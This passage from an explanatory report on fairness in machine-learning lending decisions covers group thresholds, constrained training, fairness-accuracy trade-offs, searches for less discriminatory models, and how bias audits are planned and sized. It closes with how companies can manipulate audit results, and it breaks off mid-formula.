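| True-positive rate | 80% | 70% | 83.5% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 10% | 19% |

Accuracy in B does not change, because 27 wrong refusals became correct approvals, while 27 correct refusals became wrong approvals. B's error rates move much closer to A's, although the bank did not ask for that. B's precision falls from 0.82 to 0.75, so the gap between the groups widens from about 3 points to 11.

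Half is a reasonable guess if the bank used to approve everyone who was more likely than not to repay, since the next-ranked applicants would repay slightly less than half the time. If only 22 of the 54 repaid, B's accuracy would fall to 80% and its precision to 72%.

For equal opportunity, the bank picks a true-positive rate and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. Equalised odds is harder because each group's threshold has to match both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate of the other groups. Hardt and colleagues draw a curve for each group showing both rates at every possible threshold. Where the curves don't cross at a useful point, the bank has to randomise. It sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery in between. The group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits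 how well the bank can do for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to collect better data about that group.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses the same curves to meet approximate limits on demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. It fixes a target precision, which makes the predictive parity limit linear, and then searches over targets.

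All these threshold methods require each applicant's group when the decision is made, and they openly apply a different standard to each group. That may count as disparate treatment. The reductions method can have much the same effect, but the difference is hidden inside the model.

### Which method works best?

For several years, researchers generally assumed that adjusting thresholds was too crude to be the best approach. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with their own method, called reductions, on four datasets, including census and law-school records. Adjusting thresholds removed nearly all the disparity but sometimes produced more errors than reductions did at a similar level of disparity.

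Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many such comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually required exact equality from thresholding but allowed other methods some slack, and the methods often started from models of different quality. To correct for the different starting models, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each fairness-trained model by choosing the group thresholds that maximized its accuracy, with no fairness limit, to see how good its underlying scores were. They also wrote software that finds the best thresholds for any chosen amount of slack.

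"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compared 11,000 models trained on six datasets, which ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Most of the tasks came from a US census survey, such as predicting income or health-insurance coverage. The study combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, including reductions, and tried 50 settings for each of the 20 combinations. In every case, it took the model that was most accurate when its thresholds were set without a fairness requirement, then adjusted those thresholds to limit disparity. The result matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. Reductions took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

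Hardt and colleagues had already proved a theorem that explains this. If a score is close to the true probability of the outcome, the best thresholds on that score perform nearly as well as the best possible classifier that satisfies equalised odds. The loan calculation above gives the intuition, since penalties for violating the fairness requirement shift a good learner's thresholds anyway.

The finding is strong but narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalised odds, on tabular data, in settings where the decision-maker may use group membership. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so these methods were still useful for getting better scores.

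Neural networks that work on images or text are a separate case, because nobody can assume that their scores are close to the true probabilities. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared constrained training methods for neural networks, though on census data. In one test, a small network predicted which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people, which is smooth and so avoids the problem with approval rates. Each method ran ten times. These are the average results on test data, where a lower number is better in every column:

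| Method | Error rate | Disparity in positive predictions | Disparity in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Smoothed Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |

The smoothed Lagrangian method offers the best compromise, cutting the disparity in error rates by about 30% while lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. But the test set had only 1,792 people, and several of the differences are within the variation between runs.

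The switching subgradient method reduces the loss while the constraint is satisfied and reduces the violation when it isn't. It met the limit more closely than any other method, but its disparities in actual predictions were slightly larger than with ordinary training, so equalising average loss evidently did not equalise the decisions. Kliachkin and colleagues point out that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for this kind of problem, in which both the network and the constraint are irregular and each step uses only a sample of the data.

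Troxell and colleagues build the limit into the network's last layer, which replaces the raw scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores whose group averages differ by no more than ε. For example, if two equally large groups average 0.70 and 0.50 and the limit is 0.01, the layer lowers every score in the first group by 0.095 and raises every score in the second by the same amount. A bank could also make this correction after training, but making it during training lets the network adapt to it.

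Troxell and colleagues tested the layer on small-business loans, with limits for rural and for new businesses. Across 25 random splits of the data, it improved a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 1.5% over the same correction made after training. They also trained five types of network to detect smiles in more than 200,000 photographs. The best one was right 91.8% of the time with the layer, 88.8% with the later correction, and 50.1% with a penalty strong enough to meet the limit. Penalties probably did so badly because the limits in these tests were extremely tight.

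This result is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's because the two studies used different corrections after training. Troxell and colleagues tested one that shifts scores to equalise averages, whereas Cruz and Hardt chose the most accurate thresholds for equalised odds. None of these studies compared the two corrections on images.

The layer limits only the gap in average scores, and approvals can be very unequal even when the averages are equal, as the earlier example with 0.95, 0.55 and 0.75 shows. It also works on batches, so a person's score depends on who else is in the batch, and a bank that handles one application at a time has nobody to average over. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues provide a second algorithm that lets individual batches exceed the limit but reduces the average violation over a long run of batches.

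### Why a limit met in training can fail on new data

Any of these methods can produce a model that satisfies the limit on the bank's records but breaks it on next month's applicants, even if the same kinds of people apply. The simplest reason is chance. Suppose the bank lowers B's threshold until exactly 224 of the 500 B applicants in its records qualify, and the resulting approval rates match the true rates in the wider population. In a new sample of the same size, the ratio of approval rates will fall below 0.8 about half the time.

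Optimisation makes this worse because training searches through a huge number of models for the most accurate one that just meets the limit, so it tends to pick one that meets the limit partly by luck. In the extreme case, a model flexible enough to memorise the training records gets every outcome right in both groups. Its error rates are then identical, so it satisfies equalised odds on those records, even if its error rates differ between groups on new data. *FIFA* (2022) adapts the loss function for data in which some groups or outcomes are rare. When this was combined with the reductions method, fairness carried over to new data better than with reductions alone.

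In benchmarks, models that meet a fairness limit during training can break it on test data. In one test by Kliachkin and colleagues, on people in Virginia in five categories of marital status, a network trained with a fairness penalty met every limit in training but eventually broke the one for divorced people on test data. Troxell and colleagues chose penalty weights using separate validation data, and the resulting models still often failed on the test data. In one set of their experiments, the gap was at least seven times the limit in seven of the 11 violations. Setting thresholds can also be unreliable, since Jiang and Dobriban found that estimating them from small samples can be very sensitive to noise.

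Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on how far the disparity can drift. With high probability, a group's disparity on new data exceeds the limit by an amount that usually shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A group with a hundredth as many records therefore has a bound ten times as loose. The guarantee assumes that the bank adds some slack to the limit during training, to allow for sampling error. For demographic parity the slack is

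C′ · (1/√n_a + 1/√n)

where n_a is the number of people in the group, n is the total, and C′ depends on the flexibility of the model and the desired confidence. In the loan example, with 96% confidence and the least flexible model imaginable, the slack for B comes to about 26 percentage points. B's original approval rate was less than 15 points below the overall rate, so the uncorrected model would pass. The theorem is useful for showing which groups are most at risk, but a bank of this size could not rely on it as a safeguard.

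Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, get a much tighter guarantee by setting aside part of the data. They promise that

P(D(f) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a risk of failure that the user chooses, such as 5%. The algorithm first trains a candidate model on one part of the data. It then measures the disparity on the other part, which played no role in training, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true value. If that upper limit is within ε, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model and reports that it found no solution.

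Suppose the bank's 1,500 applicants are the data it held out from training. By a standard approximation, it would have to approve about 246 people from B, a ratio of 0.88, to be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 0.8. That is a margin of about four percentage points in B's approval rate, compared with 26 under the theorem. The margin is smaller because the held-out test concerns only one model, while the theorem has to hold for every model that training might have chosen. With a tenth as many applicants, the bank would have to approve about 29 of the 50 people from B, a higher rate than in A. With so little data, a cautious algorithm will often return no model because it can't establish that the ratio is high enough.

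The guarantee holds only if the bank uses the held-out data once. A bank that fails the test, retrains and tries again on the same data gets another chance to pass by luck, just as running many significance tests produces false alarms. The guarantee also requires that the bank has recorded each person's group correctly and that future applicants come from the same population as past ones. A recession or a new advertising campaign could change the population of applicants within weeks.

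## What does a fairness constraint cost, and who pays?

A fairness constraint rules out some models, so the best remaining model can't do better on the training objective than the best model overall. How much that matters, and to whom, depends on what people count as a cost. In the loan example, suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 3.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
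| Group A | 480 | 80 | 240 |
| Group B before | 140 | 30 | 50 |
| Group B after 54 more approvals | 167 | 57 | −4 |

The bank starts with a profit of 290. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, it lowers B's threshold and approves 54 more people, half of whom repay. Those who repay bring in 27 and those who don't lose the bank 81, so profit falls to 236, a drop of 19%. Accuracy stays at 80.7%, so measuring the cost by accuracy would miss this loss.

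The bank could reach the same ratio by refusing 135 applicants in A whom it now approves. The approval rates would then be 42.5% and 34%. Nobody in B would benefit, but the bank might earn more. A loan breaks even when p − 3(1 − p) = 0, where p is the chance of repayment, so the bank can expect to lose money on any loan with p below 0.75. If 45 of the 135 would have defaulted, refusing them all forgoes 90 and saves 135, which raises profit to 335. A bank that set its threshold to maximise profit would already have refused most of these people, but one that set it at 50% to maximise accuracy would not. Accuracy falls to 77.7%, and most of the harm falls on the 90 people in A who would have repaid.

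### Equality by making people worse off

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods routinely do this. Demographic parity doesn't specify what the shared approval rate should be, so approving everyone and approving no one both satisfy it. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that complies, and accuracy falls least when the decisions changed are the ones the model is least sure about, whichever group they affect.

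Suppose the bank has already approved members of B down to a 45% chance of repayment. Approving the next one adds 0.10 expected errors (0.55 − 0.45). Refusing a member of A with a 51% chance adds only 0.02 (0.51 − 0.49). About 2.5 such refusals move the bank as far towards its limit as one approval in B, but together they add 0.05 expected errors, half as many. Training that maximises accuracy will therefore start refusing people in A.

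Mittelstadt and colleagues reran the Fairlearn toolkit's introductory example, which applies the reductions method to census records, using deeper decision trees than the original. They tried limits on selection rates, true-positive rates and true-negative rates. Each time, the gap closed partly because the better-off group did worse. Fairness reports often hide this by giving only the gap between two groups and not each group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most methods did more damage, narrowing the gap in true-positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

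How bad levelling down is depends on what the system distributes. If a cancer-screening tool misses more cancers in Black patients, a hospital can lower the threshold for flagging them and accept more false alarms. If the miss rates still differ when it can lower the threshold no further, the only way left to equalise them is to miss more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient. Levelling down is easier to defend when the good is scarce, because taking it from one group frees it for another. A bank with a fixed sum to lend could use this defence, but only if it then lent the freed money to group B. Levelling down can also work as temporary pressure. Benton County in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences until the state resolved whether its marriage law was valid, and gay and lesbian residents took this as support.

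As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group's rate to reach a floor, so lowering any group's rate brings the bank no closer to compliance. On census records, raising the floor lifted women's rate of favourable decisions until it met men's, then both rose together. For a given gap between groups, the constraint usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does. The researchers plotted these results on training data because test data made the curves noisier, so the loss of accuracy for new people is less certain.

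Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that a stricter limit on the gap between groups can leave both groups worse off. They measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive the favourable decision, and they study support vector machines, classifiers that separate approvals from refusals with a flat boundary. If a limit affects the model but still allows some gap, it can always be tightened in a way that leaves neither group better off, and for some models in a way that leaves both worse off. For example, approval rates might fall from 56% to 48% in group A and from 34% to 32% in group B. The impact ratio would improve from 0.61 to 0.67, although the bank had refused more people in both groups. Hu and Chen do not show that a typical tightening is harmful.

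Both objections apply to equality as a goal, and a minimax objective avoids them by minimising the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f)

Economists often call this Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, analyse a lender that minimises

(1 − λ) · (lender's loss) + λ · (unfairness)

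where λ is the weight on fairness. If unfairness means the refusal rate of the worse-off group, raising λ never lowers either group's approval rate. If it means the difference between the groups' refusal rates, raising λ can lower the approval rate of the better-off group. On American credit-score data, the threshold for white applicants stayed near 600 under the minimax version, but rose to 700 under the equality version when λ was about 0.4.

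A bank that cared only about lowering the highest refusal rate for any group would approve everyone, and some of those loans would hurt the borrowers.

### Loans that harm the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to borrowers after the decision. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected change from a loan is

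75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The bank in the loan example breaks even at 0.75. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would therefore gain from a loan on average, although the bank would lose. At 60%, both would lose. The 54 extra borrowers in B repay half the time, so their scores fall by an average of 37.5 points.

The researchers applied this model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, but equal true-positive rates and plain profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. A bank facing such losses lends cautiously to everyone, so matching approval rates does not make it lend to people who will probably default.

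The harm also shrinks if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, since some of the extra borrowers are then safer than they look. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest a more direct policy of maximising the group's expected improvement, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the loan example, that would mean lending to people whose chance of repayment lies between two-thirds and three-quarters. The policy requires the bank to know how a loan changes a borrower's prospects, and a credit score is a narrow measure of those because it leaves out, for instance, whether the money paid for an operation or a course.

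Delayed effects can also favour the constraint. Someone just below the break-even point who gets a loan and repays it becomes a better customer next time. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 applicants drawn from the same kind of credit data and a lender for whom a default cost five times the profit on a repaid loan. With the same changes in score after repayment and default, every minimax policy with λ below about 0.19 could be improved on. After one round of lending, some fairer policy did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. At λ = 0.19, the threshold for Black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 for a lender that ignored fairness. Under the equality version, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because refusing more white applicants, who were the majority, cost it too much.

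This is a weaker result than "fairness pays" because it compares policies on the population as it stands after the first round, leaving out what the lender lost on the extra loans in that round. A group is better off in this comparison if the lender refuses fewer of its members, whether or not their finances improve. Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case in which accuracy rose because borrowers were doing worse. They assumed that scores could only fall, and only after a default. Extra approvals led to defaults, the defaulters' scores dropped, and the model then correctly refused more of them. Meanwhile, Black applicants became less likely to repay. When they counted only the gains and losses on approved loans, the apparent improvement disappeared.

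### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel's case for a single threshold is at bottom an argument about cost. If a repaid loan earns G and a default costs L, a lender does best by approving everyone whose chance of repaying is at least

L / (G + L)

which here is 3/4. Valdrighi and colleagues give a general version, adapted from a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and others. The formula doesn't depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so the best threshold is the same for all of them. Suppose the bank uses two thresholds and ends up refusing a member of A with a 78% chance of repaying while approving a member of B with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions would raise its expected profit by 0.72, and the borrower would be less likely to default.

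Adding the borrower's interests to the formula would change the threshold, perhaps from three-quarters towards two-thirds, but the new threshold would still apply to both groups. Defending a different threshold for each group therefore requires a further premise.

One possible reason to use two thresholds is that a loan does more good in B, for instance because its members have less wealth to fall back on. Hu and Chen show that any decisions that minimise a loss are also those a social planner would choose under some weighting of different people's welfare. A single threshold implies such a weighting just as two thresholds do, so it is not a neutral default. Another possible reason is that the scores are wrong. If they understate B's chance of repaying by ten percentage points, a threshold of 0.75 requires a true chance of 0.85 from members of B. Corbett-Davies and Goel would fix the scores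 and keep the single threshold. That is better if the bank can find the error, but a bank that only suspects one doesn't know exactly what to correct.

### Accuracy against a flawed label

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025), in the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, goes further and denies any general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Accuracy measures agreement with a recorded outcome, which may be a poor stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know. If the record is biased, a constraint that lowers measured accuracy may improve the decisions. The care-management algorithm's accuracy was misleading in this way because it was trained to predict cost instead of illness.

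In the loan example, the bank loses 54 on its extra approvals because its data imply that 27 of those borrowers will default. Each of the 27 who would in fact repay reduces the loss by 4, so the loss disappears only if the data are wrong about at least 14 of them. Errors that large are possible, especially if past borrowers in B defaulted because lenders charged them higher interest, but someone has to show that the label in question is that flawed.

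Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that metrics such as equalised odds build accuracy into fairness, so the two cannot conflict. Equalised odds requires only that error rates be equal, so a bank could satisfy it by making its predictions for A as poor as those for B.

### Is a fairer model often free?

The bank's model makes 290 errors on 1,500 applicants. A model that made 290 errors on different applicants would be just as accurate. Researchers call the existence of different but equally accurate models "model multiplicity." Black and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that "in nearly all cases" an algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and they want companies to make reasonable efforts to find it. The burden of finding an alternative usually falls on plaintiffs, who are poorly placed to search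 because they did not build the model.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out when a conflict between profit and equal approval rates is mathematically unavoidable. If the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would lend to those 800 people and earn 800. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to either refuse 200 good borrowers in A and earn 600, or approve 100 defaulters in B and earn 500. A bank that earns more than 600 must therefore give up some profit to reach equal rates. The real bank earns 290, so this argument does not show that it would have to give up any.

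In general, they score a model by its true-positive rate minus λ times its false-positive rate, where λ is now the relative cost of false positives. Equal approval rates require no sacrifice as long as that score is at most

U* = 1 − min(n_A / n₊, λ · n_B / n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and p_A and p_B are the groups' base rates, with p_A higher than p_B. In the loan example, λ is 2.625 and U* is 0.75, while the bank's score is 0.36.

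The calculation shows that a better set of decisions exists, but not that a model could find it from income and payment history. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they prove that finding the least discriminatory option is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. However, a lender with full information about the population could quickly get very close to it.

### Running the search

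A simple search for a less discriminatory alternative starts from the lender's existing model. The lender trains many variants of it, for example by changing the random seed or drawing a new random sample of the training records. It measures accuracy and approval rates by group on data held out from training, discards the variants that perform too badly, and picks the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. Because it used the held-out data to choose that variant, it then has to check the result on fresh data.

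Laufer and colleagues tested a version that didn't screen for performance. They trained 10,000 variants for each combination of model and search method, drew up to 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap, and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen variants with the average variant at predicting who earns over $50,000 in census records. Utility is the score defined above.

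| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |

For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, utility rose slightly as the gap narrowed. On a much smaller set of German credit records, the gap was tiny to begin with, and no search reduced it significantly.

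These are small gains for a bank with a 22-point gap. It would have to cut the gap by about half to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 without refusing more people in A. Random variation is unlikely to achieve that, so the bank would have to include disparity in the training objective, and it could no longer count on keeping the same performance. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed a more deliberate method in 2024. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method uses a mixed-integer program, a technique for optimising over discrete choices, to find linear classifiers with a smaller disparity while limiting both false positives and false negatives.

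Some of the improvement always comes from luck. The variant with the smallest gap on the evaluation data also had the smallest gap on the test data in 73% of decision-tree searches, but in only 30% of the random-forest searches that varied the seed. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing the company for that.

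Lawsuits make the problem harder because the plaintiff can use data on applicants who arrived after the model went into use. For example, a rule could approve only those who repaid in the old records and everyone in the new records. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones, but no bank could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new people, which depends partly on how complex it is compared with the original. They favour using only the data the company had before launch to decide whether it did wrong, and all the data to decide what it should do next.

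*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's concern that multiplicity makes decisions arbitrary, since one model might refuse an applicant whom an equally good model would approve. But decisions are just as arbitrary when a lender keeps the first model it trained and never searches for others. Choosing the model with the smaller gap at least gives the lender a reason for its choice.

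### How much performance must a lender give up?

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A model that approves 54 more people in B meets that definition, because accuracy doesn't change. A bank that measured performance by profit would reject it because profit would fall by 19%.

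Even after the parties agree on a measure, they need to agree on how much loss to allow. An accuracy of 80.7% on 1,500 applicants has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the rule allows no measured loss, noise alone will disqualify some good alternatives. If it allows two points, the alternative can make 30 more errors, and if all 30 are defaults, they cost the bank 90, nearly a third of its profit.

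This dispute arose at Upstart, an American company whose software assesses applicants for personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform offered a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, a more expensive loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, would monitor the fairness of its model. The monitor found a significant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants and looked for alternative models that would narrow it. The monitorship ended in 2024 with Upstart and the monitor still disagreeing about how much predictive performance a lender should have to sacrifice for a smaller gap.

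Both positions are understandable. A small loss of accuracy can cost a lender a lot of money, as the arithmetic above shows. But if a lender may refuse any measurable loss, it can keep almost any gap by pointing to a difference in the third decimal place. The company and the monitor would have done better to set the measure and the tolerance before anyone knew which models those choices would exclude.

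### Using group membership to narrow a gap

A lower threshold for group B is the cheapest way to narrow the gap, but it may also be the hardest to defend in court, because it may count as disparate treatment even though the aim is to help. If the bank leaves the gap alone, it risks a claim of disparate impact, at least where that doctrine is still enforced. Both Liu, Dean and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the law may restrict the group thresholds in their models.

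Many developers try to avoid the problem by using group membership only while they build the model. The searches by Laufer and colleagues are a mild form of this, because they use group data to choose between finished models, and the chosen model applies the same formula to every applicant without taking the group as an input. Training under a constraint goes further, because group data shape the formula itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a finding by Lohaus and colleagues that several methods of enforcing demographic parity make statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals, whether or not they openly use a separate threshold for each group. A law that forbids only openly separate thresholds may therefore change the form of the model more than its decisions.

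Removing group membership from the inputs can also make the correction cruder. In the earlier example of two districts, the bank approved only the North, where most of group A lived. If it cannot use group membership, it can reach an impact ratio of 0.8 by also approving about 69% of the South. It would again be using the district as a substitute for race, this time to narrow the gap. In the South, 275 members of B and 69 members of A would get loans, but 125 members of B still would not.

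## How is a bias audit done, and can it be fooled?

A bank can train its model to meet a fairness limit, but it may be the only one who knows whether the model complies. Much of the work in a bias audit is deciding how the audit will be done before anyone sees the results, because those decisions can change the verdict.

### From a claim to a decision

Suppose the bank commissions an audit before releasing a new loan model. The auditor first defines the scope and states a testable claim, in this case that for personal loans, at an approval threshold of 0.80, no group's approval rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The scope must also specify whether the claim covers the model's recommendations or the decisions staff make after reading them.

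Next, the auditor chooses the data. Nobody has applied under the new model yet, so the auditor has to use past applicants and assume that future ones will resemble them. Raghavan and Kim stress that a model passes a selection-rate test only on a particular dataset. A hiring model may pass the test with applicants in New York and fail it with applicants in Atlanta. Even if the data has the right proportion of women, those women may be better qualified than the ones who will apply, and the model will then select a larger share of women in the test than in use.

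The auditor then chooses the groups to compare and the unit of analysis, which includes deciding who counts as an applicant. When software searches a recruitment site and recommends ten people to an employer, nobody has applied, so the auditor has to define the pool. It could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or only people with suitable qualifications, and each choice may give a different impact ratio.

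The plan also needs a metric, a limit and a rule for uncertainty. The auditor could fail the bank whenever the measured ratio is below 0.8, or only when the whole confidence interval is below 0.8. The first rule fails some compliant banks by chance, and the second lets some offenders through, especially small ones. The plan can allow a verdict of "inconclusive", but then it must state whether the bank may release the model in the meantime. The auditor dates the plan and deposits it with someone the bank doesn't control.

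The auditor runs the test only after this is done. The report gives the number of applicants and approvals in each group, the ratio with its confidence interval, the records left out, and any departures from the plan. A named manager at the bank decides whether to release the model and records the reasons.

### How many applicants does an audit need?

Suppose the auditor wants to tell a bank whose true impact ratio is 0.75 from one whose ratio is 0.85. The auditor checks whether the measured ratio is above or below 0.8, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. If s_A and s_B are the true approval rates, the number of applicants needed in each group is about

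n = 1.645² · [0.64 · s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)] / (0.8 · s_A − s_B)²

The part in square brackets reflects how much approval rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared distance from the limit. Chance alone moves an estimate more than 1.645 standard errors in a given direction 5% of the time.

In the loan example, the bank approves 56% of group A, so a ratio of 0.75 means it approves 42% of group B, and a ratio of 0.85 means it approves 47.6%. The formula gives 1,385 applicants per group for the first ratio and 1,405 for the second, so the auditor needs about 1,400 from each group.

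The bank has 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, so the auditor would reach the wrong verdict about 14% of the time. Even with unlimited applicants from A, the auditor would need about 860 from B. For an employer that hires only 10% of group A, the auditor would need about 14,650 applicants per group. Few employers have that many, so an audit of most selective employers can detect only large gaps.

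### What someone needs to repeat the audit

To repeat an audit, a reader needs the plan, the exact version of the model, the test records, the code that calculated the ratios and a log of every test the auditor ran. Raghavan and Kim also want firms to document how they defined the label, where the data came from and how they developed the model. Standard formats for this include datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that public bodies should require access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing in their contracts with suppliers.

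A reader can judge from documents whether the method was sensible, but needs the records themselves to check the numbers, and privacy law may stop the bank from publishing them. The bank can instead run the reader's code on its own computers, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined its welfare model. The reader then has to trust the bank to run the code honestly.

### What an auditor can establish with different access

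An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can examine the whole model. Many audits allow something in between.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing only the applicant's sex changes the answer; approval rates for applications the auditor supplies | Results for the bank's real applicants; error rates, unless the auditor has outcomes from elsewhere |
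| Outputs and individual records | Approval and error rates for any recorded group or combination; sometimes, whether the label is a poor proxy | Why the gap exists; which other models the bank considered |
| Code and training data as well | How the bank used group data; whether retraining could narrow the gap | What staff do with the scores; whether the bank uses this model in practice |

Sometimes an auditor gets only a table that counts an algorithm's right and wrong decisions by group. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance in 2021. The Institute had only such counts, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. An auditor with only a table cannot verify the counts or regroup them.

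Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and the other predicting public health insurance coverage in New York. Adding random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy did little to reduce the audits' reliability. The results were still reliable when the noise averaged about two people per count in audits of 1,000 people, and about 20 per count in audits of more than 5,000.

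Small samples were a bigger problem. When the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500 showed the gap in the wrong direction. By the usual formula, sampling error alone would reverse the gap in only about 1% and 5% of samples. The simulations also retrained the model on different splits of the data and resampled the results, which adds variation that an audit of one finished model would not have. Auditors may also draw the wrong conclusion if they query a model with records that lack one important feature, but missing unimportant features make little difference.

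An auditor who has records but not the model's outputs can train a copy of the model if the company discloses the model's type and settings. In the simulations, auditing a copy gave results as reliable as auditing the original with a test set of the same size. But the auditor had to use 70% of the records for training, and would have needed about 160% more records to get reliable results on reoffending.

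### Choosing the result that looks best

A company that reports only true numbers can still mislead by choosing which ones to report. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) defines "discrimination-hacking", or d-hacking, as choosing models based on fairness results that hold in one sample but not in general. This can happen by accident when a team tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups.

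In one study, researchers trained four types of model on mortgage records from Boston, using Fairlearn to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On its best split, however, its gap was 6.7 points, while the others had gaps of 8.4 to 12.8. A company could therefore make logistic regression look like the fairest of the four by reporting only that split.

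Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. This stops a company from choosing a split after seeing the results, but the company could still test privately before it registers or choose an easy dataset. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm could add well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to its test data. A regulator could collect the data instead, but testing software that scores video interviews requires video interviews, so the regulator might have to build a new dataset for each firm.

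*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to make a model look fair. One is to add or drop protected characteristics until a metric looks good, and the other is to try different metrics until one does. Meding and Hagendorff think remedies for selective reporting in science can also work against the first practice, but that remedies for the second are at an early stage. Fixing the audit plan in advance prevents a company from changing the metric later, but the company may already know which metric suits its model when it writes the plan.

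Critics can choose their results too. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) considers an analyst who wants to show that a fairer and equally accurate model exists, even when it doesn't. The analyst can keep trying different splits of the data until one gives a false positive. The paper proposes requiring the median p-value over many splits to be below 2.5%, so that about half the splits must show a strong result. It proves that this test is harder to manipulate than one that uses a single split.

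### Giving the auditor different answers

A company that can recognise an auditor's queries can answer them differently from everyone else's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the results.

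Changing a few answers can be enough. To bring a gap of d down to a limit of ε, a company must change at least

(d − ε) · n_min

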